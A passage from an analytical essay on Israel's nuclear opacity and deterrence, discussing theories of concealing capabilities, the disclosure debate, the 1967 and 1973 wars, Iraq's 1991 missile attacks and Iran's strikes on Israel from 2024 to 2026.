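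It also does not cover a programme that takes several steps. In their conclusion, Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a state partway through may invite a pre-emptive attack while one that has finished may not. This is the pattern in the second inequality, but they left the problem for later work. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, adds a second opponent. One adversary would attack if the country were weak, and the other would strike first if the country were becoming strong. Depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is, vagueness can then be the best policy, because any clear statement would provoke one of them. In the 1960s Israel arguably faced both dangers from one country, Nasser's Egypt.

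### Green and Long on secret capabilities

States conceal weapons not only because of political risk but also because some weapons stop working once the enemy understands them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, call these weapons clandestine capabilities and ask when a state should reveal one to influence a rival.

The starting assumption is that a secret capability exploits a weakness the enemy could repair. Unlike a tank, which still works after the enemy has read about it, a cyberattack may fail once the enemy has patched the software. Keeping the weapon secret preserves it for war but gives up its influence in peacetime. The enemy may doubt a claim made without proof, but proof may reveal enough for the enemy to repair the weakness and make the weapon useless.

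Long explained the argument in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). A state's decision to hide or reveal a capability should depend on whether it has other ways of doing the same job and how quickly the enemy could counter it. A state should hide a unique capability that the enemy could easily counter. It can reveal one that has substitutes and would take the enemy years to counter. Mixed cases call for judgement.

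The benefit of revealing a weapon also depends on timing. In a major war, the owner will use what it has. In a crisis, a revelation may make the enemy back down, but the enemy can then repair the weakness and return two years later. Green and Long think revealing works best in long peacetime competitions, where it can influence what a rival builds.

Their main case is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the tracking gave Washington a warning of war that it could not easily replace. American officials kept it secret because they expected the Soviets to find a remedy if they learned of it. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy revealed it to Moscow. The Soviet navy then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines nearer home, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability they had lost. By the 1980s the Americans were confident that Soviet shipyards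 would struggle to build quiet submarines even if Moscow knew about the tracking. Admirals began to describe it openly to Congress, partly to persuade Moscow that it could not compete. Long judges that this was fairly effective, though one former policymaker's account of what the Americans intended does not establish how it affected Moscow.

A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Green and Long argue that Washington apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets know the technology was real while feeding them false details. In his review, Holmes thinks this should be the normal aim, and that the choice between concealing and revealing is therefore less stark than Green and Long suggest. He adds that a weapon kept too secret for anyone to practise with may fail when it is needed. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological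 Diffusion Risks*, part of a published exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss another danger, that revealed technology will spread.

By Green and Long's standard, an Israeli bomb is not a clandestine capability, because an Egyptian or Iranian government that learns of it has no countermeasure that would neutralise it. That government can disperse its forces, buy missile defences or build its own bomb, but the Israeli weapon still works. The locations of launchers and submarines do need secrecy, because an enemy who finds them can destroy them. Green and Long's argument therefore gives Israel a good reason to hide operational details but almost none to hide the arsenal's existence, so the reasons for that silence have to be political. An AI lead might be much closer to their definition if rivals could copy or counter it once they understood it.

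### The dispute over disclosure

The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman made the best-known case for an open deterrent in his book *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (1982). He proposed that Israel declare its nuclear posture and, relying on that deterrent, withdraw from most of the territory it had occupied in 1967. He thought Arab leaders cared enough about potential losses to be deterred, and that both sides needed open discussion to learn how to live with nuclear weapons.

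Feldman wrote four years before Vanunu's leak, when an adversary could still reasonably doubt that Israel had working weapons, so an announcement might have raised *p* a good deal. The leak then produced much of that increase without an announcement. Feldman's point about learning holds up better, because a leak about plutonium production does not reveal which attacks Israel would answer with a nuclear weapon.

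Defenders of opacity reply that Israel would now gain very little from an announcement. E-International Relations argues that Iran's leaders already know Israel has nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a nuclear attack. An announcement, it argues, would probably harm relations with Washington and Cairo and strengthen Iran's complaint about double standards. In its view, Israel relied mainly on conventional superiority for deterrence, with nuclear weapons as insurance against a large, unforeseen war.

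The American political scientist Louis René Beres has long argued for disclosure, and renewed the case after the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026. He wants Israel to move from deliberate ambiguity to "selective nuclear disclosure", which he sets out most fully in JURIST's *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War*. Israel could do this without an announcement, by letting information leak about how it protects its weapons, how they would get past an enemy's defences and in what circumstances it would fire them.

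Beres worries mainly about *u* and about whether the weapons would survive a first strike. An enemy may accept that Israel has the bomb and still think that its forces are vulnerable or its leaders unwilling to use it. He suggests that weapons that seem too destructive may deter less, because nobody expects their owner to use them. In the first inequality, a smaller weapon with an *L* of 200 and a *u* of 0.06 would produce an expected loss of 12 and deter an attack worth 10. A huge one with an *L* of 1,000 and a *u* of 0.001 would produce an expected loss of 1 and fail to deter it. This is a coherent argument for letting Iran know about smaller weapons, if Israel has them, but doing so would also make nuclear use more thinkable, which many people would consider harmful in itself.

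He also wants nuclear threats to cover more kinds of attack. In *Creating Israel's National Security Strategy*, a June 2026 paper for the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, he argued that Israel would otherwise have to live with continual threats from conventional ballistic missiles and from chemical or biological weapons. The paper responded to a legal requirement that each new Israeli government write a national security strategy within 150 days.

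This is the hardest part of his case to accept, because disclosure does not by itself make a threat believable. Schelling wrote of American promises to defend allies that saying one would fight does not make it true, and that even when it is true, people may not believe it. He thought a state had to put itself where it could not avoid responding, or where failing to respond would harm it too much. Israel would find that difficult for a conventional missile attack, because its leaders could still answer with aircraft, and every enemy would know they preferred to do so.

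Beres has a better case on threats to Israel's survival, where Israel's willingness to use nuclear weapons is already credible but an enemy might misjudge whether they would reach their targets. Israel could still keep its opacity while making the selective disclosures he recommends, as long as it leaked the information and the government never confirmed it. He and the defenders of opacity therefore differ more in the terms they use than in the policies they support.

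In *After the Recent War with Iran*, Beres (2025) acknowledges the political objections to disclosure. He reports that the mood in Israel is against it because people see no reason to "stir the pot" if deterrence is working. He answers that Israel's enemies are changing and that the benefits of disclosure would outweigh any new pressure to join the NPT, but he estimates neither the benefits nor the pressure. He also doubts that disclosure would end Iran's hostility, and thinks Israel might still have to launch pre-emptive strikes.

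The real disagreement is over red lines. E-International Relations concedes that a stated doctrine could prevent misunderstandings in a crisis, when leaders under stress tend to fall back on procedures written beforehand. Its partial answer is that uncertainty also deters and that leaders like to keep their options open. The first inequality shows how publishing a red line could weaken deterrence. Suppose that an enemy certain of the arsenal thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation for a serious but survivable attack. The expected loss is 20, so an attack worth 10 is not worthwhile. If Israel then announced that it would use nuclear weapons only to prevent its own destruction, and the enemy believed it, *u* for this attack might fall to 0.1 per cent and the expected loss to 1. The attack would then be worthwhile, and the announcement would have clarified only the most extreme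 threat, which was already credible.

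## The wars of 1967 and 1973

Israel fought two large wars against Arab armies while it was building its nuclear arsenal. In June 1967 it had, by the usual account, two or three improvised devices that its enemies knew nothing about. By October 1973 it probably had ten to twenty bombs, according to *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen, 2013). Egypt and Syria attacked that month even though Egypt's new president, Anwar Sadat, had spoken publicly of these weapons.

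### Dimona and the crisis of May 1967

Nasser had twice threatened preventive war over Dimona before the crisis that led to the Six-Day War. On 13 May 1967 Soviet officials wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Nasser sent his army into the Sinai Peninsula, told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June and destroyed most of Egypt's air force that morning.

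Egyptian aircraft flew reconnaissance near the Dimona reactor on 17 and 26 May 1967, and Israeli fighters failed to intercept them. The historian Michael Oren writes in *Six Days of War* (2002) that the flights alarmed Israel's leaders, who thought Egypt might be about to bomb the reactor. Their fear was reasonable, since according to Oren, Egypt's military commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, had planned an air offensive for late May with Dimona among its targets, but Nasser cancelled it. Israel guarded the site so nervously that on the first day of the war one of its anti-aircraft missiles shot down a damaged Israeli jet that had strayed too close.

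Israel could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, so suspicion of the programme could have provoked an attack, but that does not mean Dimona caused the crisis. Nasser's speeches that month were mainly about Syria, the straits and the Palestinians. He also cancelled the offensive that would have hit the reactor, which is hard to explain if he meant to destroy it. The reactor would have been an obvious target in any war, so the flights and Amer's plan may show only that Egyptian planners were thorough. Dimona probably influenced Israel's decisions more than Egypt's, because fear of losing it gave Israeli commanders another reason to strike first.

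In *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007), Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez argued that the Soviet Union engineered the crisis to stop the Israeli bomb. By their account, the Israeli communist leader Moshe Sneh told the Soviet ambassador in December 1965 that Israel intended to build one. Moscow then set out to provoke Israel into attacking first, so that Soviet forces would have an excuse to intervene and destroy the reactor at Dimona. Ginor and Remez also believe that Soviet pilots made the May flights in the still-experimental MiG-25 "Foxbat".

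Much of their evidence comes from Soviet veterans who recalled, decades later, orders to prepare for operations against Israel. Nobody has produced a Soviet document that sets out the plan. A Russian air force spokesman wrote in 2007 that a Soviet pilot had flown over Israel in a MiG-25 in 1967. He may have had the wrong year, because the well-documented MiG-25 flights from Egypt began in 1971. Galia Golan, a specialist in Soviet policy, concluded in the *Journal of Cold War Studies* in 2006 that Moscow did not want a war. Soviet leaders pressed Nasser in late May not to strike first.

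Ginor and Remez can answer that the plan required Israel to attack first, and that Israel won too quickly for Soviet forces to intervene. Both answers are possible, but they leave little evidence that could count against the theory. A simpler explanation is that Moscow wanted to help its Syrian ally and miscalculated.

### The plan for a demonstration explosion

Yitzhak Ya'akov, the army's liaison with the nuclear project, said that after he saw technicians working on a "spider-like" device in late May, he decided the army needed a plan for using it. Cohen's 2019 study describes the plan, which Ya'akov called Shimshon, after the biblical Samson. Two of Israel's largest helicopters would fly to a desolate part of eastern Sinai, one with civilian technicians and the device, the other with a small military team under Ya'akov. They would set up radio links to the prime minister and the chief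 of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, who by Ya'akov's account had approved the plan.

The Independent's *‘Last secret’ of 1967 war* reports that Israel meant the plan to frighten the Arab states into backing off and would have carried it out only if it feared losing. Israel won so quickly that nobody moved the device to Sinai.

According to Ynet, the military censor stopped an Israeli newspaper from printing Ya'akov's story in 2001, and it came out only in 2017, after his death. Oren, by then an Israeli government minister, rejected the story (JTA, *Six-Day War expert Michael Oren rejects NYT report of nuclear doomsday plan*, 2017). A researcher whose work *The New York Times* had partly relied on denied that Israel had a bomb in 1967 (Somfalvi, *Israeli researcher refutes NYT report that Israel had nuclear bomb in '67*). But Cohen thinks the testimony of a second witness, Geisler, supports his own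 view (The Times of Israel, *'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object with awe'*).

Ya'akov sometimes described the Shimshon plan as a real military operation and sometimes as an amateurish improvisation. Cohen concludes that it was mostly an exercise in planning for an unlikely situation, and that Israel's leaders were neither seriously considering a nuclear explosion nor well prepared for one.

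Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, writes that on 1 June, a few hours after Moshe Dayan became defence minister, Peres suggested a nuclear test in southern Israel to deter the Arabs and prevent the war. Nobody took up the suggestion. Tzvi Tzur, a former chief of staff who became Dayan's senior aide that month, confirmed in Lev Tov (2001), *Interview with Tzvi Tzur*, that officials had looked into the technical side of a test, but he found it odd that Peres would have seriously proposed one.

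By these accounts, the 1967 war reveals little about deterrence, because Egypt could not have feared devices it did not know about. Some Israelis have nevertheless counted the war as a failure of the deterrent, even though Israel struck first. Arnan Azaryahu, a political aide and a central source on the 1973 war, said in a 1995 interview quoted by Raz that the Arabs already believed in the bomb in 1967 "and they launched the Six Day War". Dayan's view seems more realistic. Yuval Ne'eman, a physicist and defence adviser, told Cohen that when he briefed Dayan on the devices, Dayan said the capability was not for now, but perhaps for the next round.

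### What Egypt and Syria wanted in 1973

The next war began on 6 October 1973. Quandt (2023), who handled the Middle East on the US National Security Council staff during the war, writes that Meir was convinced Israel could easily defeat Egypt if deterrence failed. She was thinking of Israel's conventional forces and its victory in 1967.

*The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013), written for CNA, a federally funded American research centre, is the fullest study of the war's nuclear side. In its account, Sadat wanted to recover the land Egypt had lost in 1967 and concluded that neither Israel nor the United States would negotiate seriously with a defeated country. He needed a military success, but a small one would be enough. Raz puts the Egyptian objective at ten kilometres east of the Suez Canal. The Israeli strategist Yair Evron put the outer limit at the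 Mitla and Gidi passes, 30 to 40 kilometres east of the canal. Sinai is about 200 kilometres wide, so either line was far from Israel itself.

Syria's aims were also limited, but they brought its army much closer to Israeli towns. Syria planned to retake the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967, and reach the Jordan River. The high command ordered its troops not to go further without new instructions.

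Both attacks went well at first. By 7 October Egypt had about 90,000 men and 850 tanks across the canal and had overrun most of the Israeli strongpoints there. Syrian forces held more than half of the Golan and were a few kilometres above the towns of Galilee. An Israeli counterattack in Sinai failed on 8 October with heavy tank losses. Israel then recovered, and by the end of the war it had some troops west of the canal and others about 40 kilometres from Damascus.

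### Why the war aims were limited

The Israeli scholar Shlomo Aronson argued that Egypt and Syria may have chosen to fight on the edge of the occupied territories in 1973 because they feared a nuclear threat if they approached Israel's pre-1967 borders, especially if Israeli towns suffered. Sadat gave this argument some support when he reportedly told Ezer Weizman, the Israeli defence minister, that he had never meant to go deeper into Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". However, the remark comes through Weizman, and Sadat had a motive to make it, since it let him present Egypt's short advance as prudence rather than weakness.

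Evron thought the arsenal had no significant effect on the plans, because Sadat never expected his army to get further than the passes. Israel's air force had destroyed Egyptian armour in the open desert in 1967. Egypt therefore built one of the world's densest networks of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, and its infantry could hold ground only under their protection. Saad el-Shazly, Egypt's chief of staff during the war, wrote in his memoirs that this was why he limited the advance to ten kilometres. According to him, Egypt showed the Syrians the plan to reach the passes in order to bring them into the war.

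On 14 October Sadat ordered his tanks towards the passes to relieve the pressure on Syria. Egypt lost about 250 of them in a day after they left their missile cover. The losses confirmed the danger that Shazly had planned around, and the attack showed that Sadat was willing to cross the ten-kilometre line when he had a strong enough reason. But his tanks were still far from Israel's old border, so the attack does not show what he would have done there.

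Separating the two explanations would take evidence about cases in which they predict different decisions.

| Evidence | If the arsenal set the limits | If conventional weakness set them |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian planning papers | Officers discussed nuclear retaliation when they chose where to stop | They worked from missile range and expected losses |
| Plans for a stronger Egyptian army | It would still stop well short of the 1967 border | The objectives would move east as the army improved |
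| Syrian orders in case Israel's defence collapsed | Stop at the Jordan, even with the road open | Continue as far as supplies allowed |

Egypt's security archives are closed, and Colby and colleagues judged that Syrian records were unlikely to help either. Israel captured some Egyptian military documents during the war, and Evron concluded from them that Egypt's objectives were "limited and primarily political". This confirms that Egypt's objectives were limited, but it does not explain why.

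For Egypt, the conventional explanation is better supported and is enough by itself to account for the plan. Syria is harder to explain because its troops stopped on 7 October with daylight left and what seemed to be an open road ahead. The military historian Martin van Creveld suggested that Israel might have passed a veiled nuclear hint to Damascus, but he said he was speculating. Heavy casualties, fuel shortages, fear of attacks on their flanks and a rigid habit of waiting for follow-on units could also have stopped the Syrians.

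Colby and colleagues think the arsenal had some effect on Arab aims, but that Arab leaders thought much more about Israel's conventional superiority and American support. They also suggest that Sadat probably gave the nuclear question little attention because he expected Israel to use the bomb only if its existence was in danger. Both judgements can be true, because Sadat may have concluded long before the war that he could not threaten Israel's survival, and then had no need to think about the bomb when planning an attack in Sinai.

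### Dayan's proposal of 7 October

Dayan visited both fronts on the second day of the 1973 war and afterwards spoke of the destruction of the "Third Temple", meaning the state of Israel. At 2:50 p.m. he joined Meir and her closest ministers in her office. The minutes, which the Israel State Archives released in 2010, record him saying that the Arabs intended "to conquer Israel, to eliminate the Jews". The minutes end at 4:20, when most of the staff left and the ministers stayed.

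Azaryahu was an aide to Israel Galili, one of the ministers in the room, and said that Galili told him immediately afterwards what had happened. In his account, Dayan then wanted to bring in Shalheveth Freier, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who was waiting outside. Dayan asked Meir to let Freier prepare a demonstration of Israel's nuclear capability, so that carrying it out later would take minutes instead of hours. Galili and Yigal Allon, who had opposed basing Israel's defence on nuclear weapons in 1962, objected strongly, and Meir refused.

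Cohen recorded this account in 2008, when Azaryahu was 91. It is secondhand, and some details are wrong. For example, Azaryahu recalled that an appointment was discussed at the meeting, but it came up elsewhere. He also could not give the date, so Cohen worked it out. But Azaryahu had told Cohen the same story several times before, including in the 1995 interview, where he described "threats or a test explosion or the like".

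Haim Bar-Lev, who commanded the southern front later in the war, wrote in his notes that Meir told him Dayan had spoken of using non-conventional means if a retreat in Sinai did not help. Bar-Lev had the notes typed up after the war, and his family released them only in 2013, but he heard about the proposal from Meir rather than Galili. Because accounts of the same meeting came separately from Meir and Galili, Dayan probably proposed something of the kind.

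Many writers treat the proposal as a sign of panic. Raz points out that it also fitted Dayan's long-held views. Dayan wanted Israel to rely openly on nuclear deterrence, partly because he thought that would make it easier to give up occupied land.

### The alleged missile alert

*Time* magazine reported in April 1976 that Meir had let Dayan activate the arsenal and that technicians had assembled 13 bombs in 78 hours. Hersh went further in *The Samson Option*, writing that the war cabinet decided on 8 October to arm missiles and eight aircraft, and to tell Washington in order to force an airlift of weapons. Neither named a source who could confirm the story. Freier and Ne'eman publicly rejected Hersh's account, though each had reason to protect Israel's silence. The claim still circulates as fact, for instance in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Yom Kippur War* (2022).

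Quandt is the only named American official to support any part of the account of an alert. He wrote in 1991 that Washington knew Israel had put its Jericho missiles on alert. He did not know what warheads they carried, but thought conventional ones would make little sense on such inaccurate missiles. Colby and colleagues spent almost a year searching open and classified American archives for confirmation and found none. Kissinger and his deputy denied that there had been an alert. James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, could not recall one, though he gave Quandt an "A grade" for reliability.

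Colby and colleagues nevertheless believed him. They concluded that Israel probably raised the readiness of some nuclear forces early in the war, as a precaution rather than a signal, and that Dayan may have ordered it without Meir's approval. Shimon Peres had said there was at most an "operational check". Cohen, who worked on the study, later mentioned evidence that nuclear components went to air bases, but did not consider it solid enough to show who had ordered what.

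Raz thinks the early alert never happened and that Quandt probably confused it with an event around 17 October, after an American satellite found Soviet Scud missiles in the Nile Delta. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, sent out a Jericho battery in response. According to Ne'eman, Elazar ordered his men not to camouflage it, so that Soviet satellites would see it and Moscow would tell Sadat. The Egyptians "had to guess which warheads" the missiles had.

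This is a plausible explanation of a memory whose date had already shifted by a day or two between interviews, but it is not proof, because a quiet check of the missiles on 7 or 8 October might have left few records. Raz also concludes that Israel did no nuclear signalling in the first days of the war. If Ne'eman described the later Jericho deployment correctly, however, Israel then used opacity deliberately by showing Egypt a missile and relying on Egypt's suspicions that Israel had nuclear weapons.

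### Did Israel use the bomb to get the airlift?

Hersh's claim of nuclear blackmail does not fit the dates well. Israel asked for arms on 9 October, and Nixon agreed that day to replace its losses. The large American airlift began only on 13 or 14 October, after Sadat had rejected a ceasefire and the Soviet Union had started flying supplies to its allies. If a nuclear threat had frightened Washington on 9 October, the airlift should have begun sooner. Colby and colleagues also found no mention of Israeli nuclear activity in the minutes of the committee that managed the crisis, although the committee discussed Soviet threats at length later that month.

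Kissinger used the word "blackmail" in his memoirs. Colby and colleagues think he was referring to a proposal by Israel's ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, that Meir fly to Washington to plead for weapons.

A weaker claim is more believable: the arsenal may have made Washington a little less willing to risk an Israeli defeat. Quandt doubts that Israel made any threat, but he wrote that American officials knew a desperate Israel might turn to its nuclear weapons, which created "a kind of blackmail potential". He also reported that an American ambassador had heard Kissinger mention "intimations" that Israel might go nuclear if supplies did not arrive quickly. William Colby, the CIA director in 1973, recalled that the question was at most at the back of officials' minds and did not affect their judgement. Even this small effect is hard to show, because Washington already wanted to prevent a Soviet-armed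 victory and was under strong pressure at home to help Israel.

### Guessing where the threshold was

Israel never told Egypt or Syria which attacks it would answer with nuclear weapons, so Sadat had to infer this from what Israel had at stake. He seems to have judged that Israel would use the bomb to save itself but not to keep the east bank of the Suez Canal. If so, he could be certain that the weapons existed and still attack. A public Israeli declaration in 1972 would not have changed this calculation.

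Sadat's guess about Israel was better than the Israeli leaders' guess about him. On 7 October 1973 Meir saw "no reason why they [the Arabs] would stop", and Allon agreed with Dayan's bleak assessment. Sadat had tried to signal that his aims were limited, including in a message to Washington around the start of the war, but Israel's leaders were not confident that they were. Egypt had designed the war to stay far below the nuclear threshold, but for an afternoon it looked to some of them like a war for survival.

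Publishing the threshold would not have removed that danger, because Dayan could still have thought on 7 October that the Arabs were about to cross it. The ministers who disagreed with him disputed his view of how badly the battle was going, and Meir could wait a few days to find out who was right, which helped their case.

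## Missile attacks by Iraq and Iran

The 1973 war was a weak test of whether nuclear weapons protect Israel itself, because Egypt and Syria fought it on land Israel had occupied in 1967. Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991, and Iran has done so since 2024. Leaders in both countries believed Israel had nuclear weapons and attacked anyway. The belief may still have affected which weapons they used and what they tried to achieve.

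### Iraq's missiles in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991. Israel was not in the coalition, but Iraq started firing missiles at it the next day. The missiles were Soviet Scuds that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly further. Iraq launched 43 of them at Israeli cities, all with conventional warheads, according to *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013). Other counts range from 38 to 42, perhaps because some missiles broke up in flight.

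The attacks damaged about 4,000 buildings and injured several hundred people. Twenty Israelis died, nearly all from heart attacks or from misusing their gas masks, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011). Iraq also fired at the nuclear complex at Dimona. Iraqi engineers filled one warhead with cement instead of explosives, an allusion to Palestinian stone-throwers. Iraq called the attack revenge for Israel's 1981 air raid on an Iraqi reactor.

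Saddam probably hoped Israel would strike back, which would have made it hard for Egypt, Saudi Arabia and other Arab states to stay in the coalition. President George H. W. Bush pressed Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, to hold back. Bush sent Patriot air-defence batteries and assigned coalition aircraft to hunt for the launchers. His officials also refused to give Israel the identification codes its pilots would have needed to fly safely among coalition aircraft. Shamir decided not to retaliate.

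### What Saddam expected Israel to do

Brands and Palkki used the captured Iraqi recordings, an unusually direct record of what an adversary thought about Israel's arsenal, to work out why Saddam wanted nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s he hoped to fight a long war of attrition that would push Israel out of the territory it had taken in 1967, and he wanted a bomb to cancel out the Israeli nuclear threat he had predicted in 1978. In March 1979 he privately told Iraqi officials that they should ask the Soviet Union for a single weapon, which Iraq would hold in reserve unless Israel attacked civilian targets in Iraq or Syria.

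Saddam told his own officials that Israel's nuclear arsenal was the obstacle to a large attack, which is some of the best evidence that it discouraged one. But he might not have attacked even if Israel had had no bomb. Iraq has no border with Israel, and Saddam never worked out how to supply an army so far from home or whether Syria and Jordan would cooperate.

In 1990, Saddam was still sure that Israel had nuclear weapons. In *A Meeting of Saddam Hussein* (1990), a transcript that the Wilson Center Digital Archive dates to December of that year, he told young Jordanian visitors that Iraq would answer an Israeli nuclear attack with nerve-gas missiles, and admitted that these would do less damage. He also described a recording in which, he claimed, the Saudi foreign minister said Israel had 47 nuclear warheads and 200 nuclear bombs.

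A few weeks later Saddam ordered the missile attacks. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) includes a translated recording from 17 or 18 January 1991. In it, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would strike Tel Aviv and Israel's other main cities that day. Tariq Aziz, his foreign minister, asked whether the missiles would be conventional. Saddam said they would, and that Iraq would use its other warheads "in return for the warheads they use". He expected Israel to reply with conventional missiles. The men then discussed whether those would be Israel's Jerichos or American Pershings, which Israel never had.

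Saddam was certain that Israel had nuclear weapons but thought it unlikely to use them in response to conventional missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay traces his confidence to the chemical arsenal Iraq had built during its war with Iran in the 1980s. He thought Israel would not dare to use nuclear or chemical weapons, because Iraq could fire chemical ones at its cities. Golov connects the episode to the stability-instability paradox, in which two enemies who fear each other's worst weapons may both feel safer fighting with lesser ones.

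Saddam and his colleagues discussed the attacks again in January 1995. Elias Farah, an intellectual of the ruling Ba'ath Party, suggested that Israel could not have used an atomic bomb during the war because it would have harmed American soldiers. This was hindsight, and the men wanted to remember the attacks as a triumph. But if any of them already believed Farah's argument in 1991, the presence of an American army nearby had weakened Israel's deterrent.

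### Why Iraq held back its chemical warheads

Iraq had used gas on a large scale against Iran. In April 1990 Saddam threatened to "make fire eat up half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq, and many Israelis expected gas when the first missiles landed. None of the missiles carried gas, which historians have attributed to the poor quality of Iraq's chemical warheads, American threats and Israel's nuclear arsenal.

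Before the war, it was unclear how well the warheads would spread a chemical agent, according to an assessment in GulfLINK (1995), the Pentagon's collection of declassified Gulf War papers. But Palkki, in a talk summarised in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), did not think technical problems were enough to explain Iraq's restraint. Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes, told Saddam in January 1991 that the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and the conventional attacks showed that Iraqi missiles could reach Israel. The quality of the warheads may still have mattered a little, because Saddam would have gained less from an unreliable weapon, especially against people with gas masks, while running the same risk.

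Many writers think American threats explain Iraq's restraint. In early January, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq in terms its leaders could take as a nuclear threat. Palkki objects that Saddam already thought the United States might use nuclear weapons even if Iraq did not use gas. Iraq had dispersed its best troops and rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. In a recording from 29 December 1990, one of Saddam's colleagues complains that lecturers are frightening the public with details of an atomic bomb's effects.

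This weakens the American explanation but does not refute it. Saddam had reason to hold back only if using gas would make a nuclear strike more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that he put the chance of a strike at 20 per cent if he used only conventional warheads and 25 per cent if he used gas. Only the extra 5 percentage points would have counted against using gas. If he thought the chance would rise to 80 per cent, the warning gave him a very strong reason for restraint. The same reasoning applies to his fear that the Americans would overthrow him. Palkki points out that Saddam believed they had wanted to do so since the late 1970s, but Saddam could still have expected them to try harder if he used gas.

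In a recording from late 1990, one of Saddam's advisers proposed that Iraq repeat its threat to use chemical weapons. Aziz objected that this would give Iraq's enemies "an excuse for a nuclear attack", and the adviser agreed and added that the same was true of Israel. Saddam replied that Iraq would strike them with everything it had. The exchange shows that at least some people around him thought about the Israeli bomb when they discussed chemical weapons. But they were mainly worried about the Americans, and the effect of Israel's arsenal can't be separated from that of the American one in this conversation.

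In early February Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, suggested in a television interview that Israel might answer a chemical attack with unconventional weapons. He was in effect hinting at a threat that Israel would not make openly. Iraq had by then been firing conventional missiles for two weeks, so the remark cannot explain why it had not used chemical warheads before then.

*A Pair of Mass Destruction Wild Cards*, a Los Angeles Times article from shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, credits both governments with deterring Saddam by making clear that they would respond to a gas attack by destroying his regime. Golov, who had the captured records, gives deterrence by either country only a minor role. In his view, Saddam was prepared to use unconventional weapons against Israel under certain conditions that never arose.

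Golov's conclusion does not explain why Saddam set those conditions. The recording of January 1991 suggests that he meant to use gas in reply to unconventional weapons, and fear of a nuclear response is an obvious reason for such a rule. He also relied on his chemical warheads to deter Israel from using its bomb, and firing them first would have ended that deterrent. Under either explanation, the Israeli arsenal was part of the reason for his restraint, but the recordings do not show that it was the main reason. Other evidence may be lost, since Golov notes that Saddam ordered his staff not to document secret weapons projects and later appointed a committee to erase existing records.

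### Iran's attacks from 2024 to 2026

For decades Iran fought Israel mainly through armed groups it supported, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. It first attacked Israel from its own territory in April 2024. The table's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Associated Press reports at the time, which relied mostly on Israeli officials.

| Iranian attack | What came before it | Scale | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
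| 13–14 April 2024 | An air strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus | More than 300 drones and missiles | None |
| 1 October 2024 | The killing of Hamas and Hezbollah leaders | At least 180 ballistic missiles | One Palestinian in the West Bank |
| 13–24 June 2025 | An Israeli air offensive against Iran | More than 550 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones | 28 in Israel |
| 28 February–8 April 2026 | An American and Israeli air offensive against Iran | Daily missile barrages | 15 in Israel by 21 March |

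In April 2024 Israel and its partners shot down almost everything Iran fired, and a young girl was the only person seriously hurt. Iran's mission to the United Nations announced the same night that the matter could be "deemed concluded". Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan. After Iran attacked again in October, Israel bombed Iranian air defences and missile factories.

Israel started the June 2025 war by attacking Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran's government later said that more than 1,000 Iranians had been killed.

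The war of 2026 was much deadlier. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by firing missiles at Israel every day (*Iran missile strikes wound over 100 two south Israel towns*, Al-Monitor, 2026). Its deadliest strike killed nine people in the town of Beit Shemesh on 1 March. By 21 March, Iran's state broadcaster put the country's death toll above 1,500 (Magdy, Lidman and Lawless, *Israel says ‘war is not close to ending’*, Associated Press, 2026). Later counts put the number killed at 26 in Israel and from about 3,400 to more than 7,600 in Iran.

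On 7 June, Iran fired missiles at Israel for the first time since a ceasefire began on 8 April (KSHB, *Israel says Iran launched missiles at it in the first such bombardment*, 2026). Israel had bombed Beirut's southern suburbs earlier that day, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards called their missiles a "warning", according to Space War's *Iran launches missiles at Israel for first time since Mideast truce*. Donald Trump told a reporter that he would ask Netanyahu not to retaliate, much as Bush had asked Shamir in 1991.

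Fighting resumed on 8 July. In early November the United States was still carrying out limited strikes on Iran while Qatar mediated, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump says US launched ‘minor’ strikes on Iran*. Iran then attacked an American radar at a base in Bahrain. Qatar warned on 17 November that the attack seriously threatened the chances of an agreement, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar calls for restraint after Iranian attack on US military target* (2026). The war had not ended by the start of December.

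### The strikes on Dimona and Arad

On the evening of 21 March 2026, Iranian ballistic missiles hit Dimona and Arad, two towns in the Negev desert near Israel's nuclear research centre. Israeli interceptors missed them, and the missiles tore open apartment buildings. Ambulance crews at first counted 33 people injured in Dimona and 84 in Arad, according to NDTV (2026). The health ministry later raised the counts to 64 and 116, WYSU (2026) reported.

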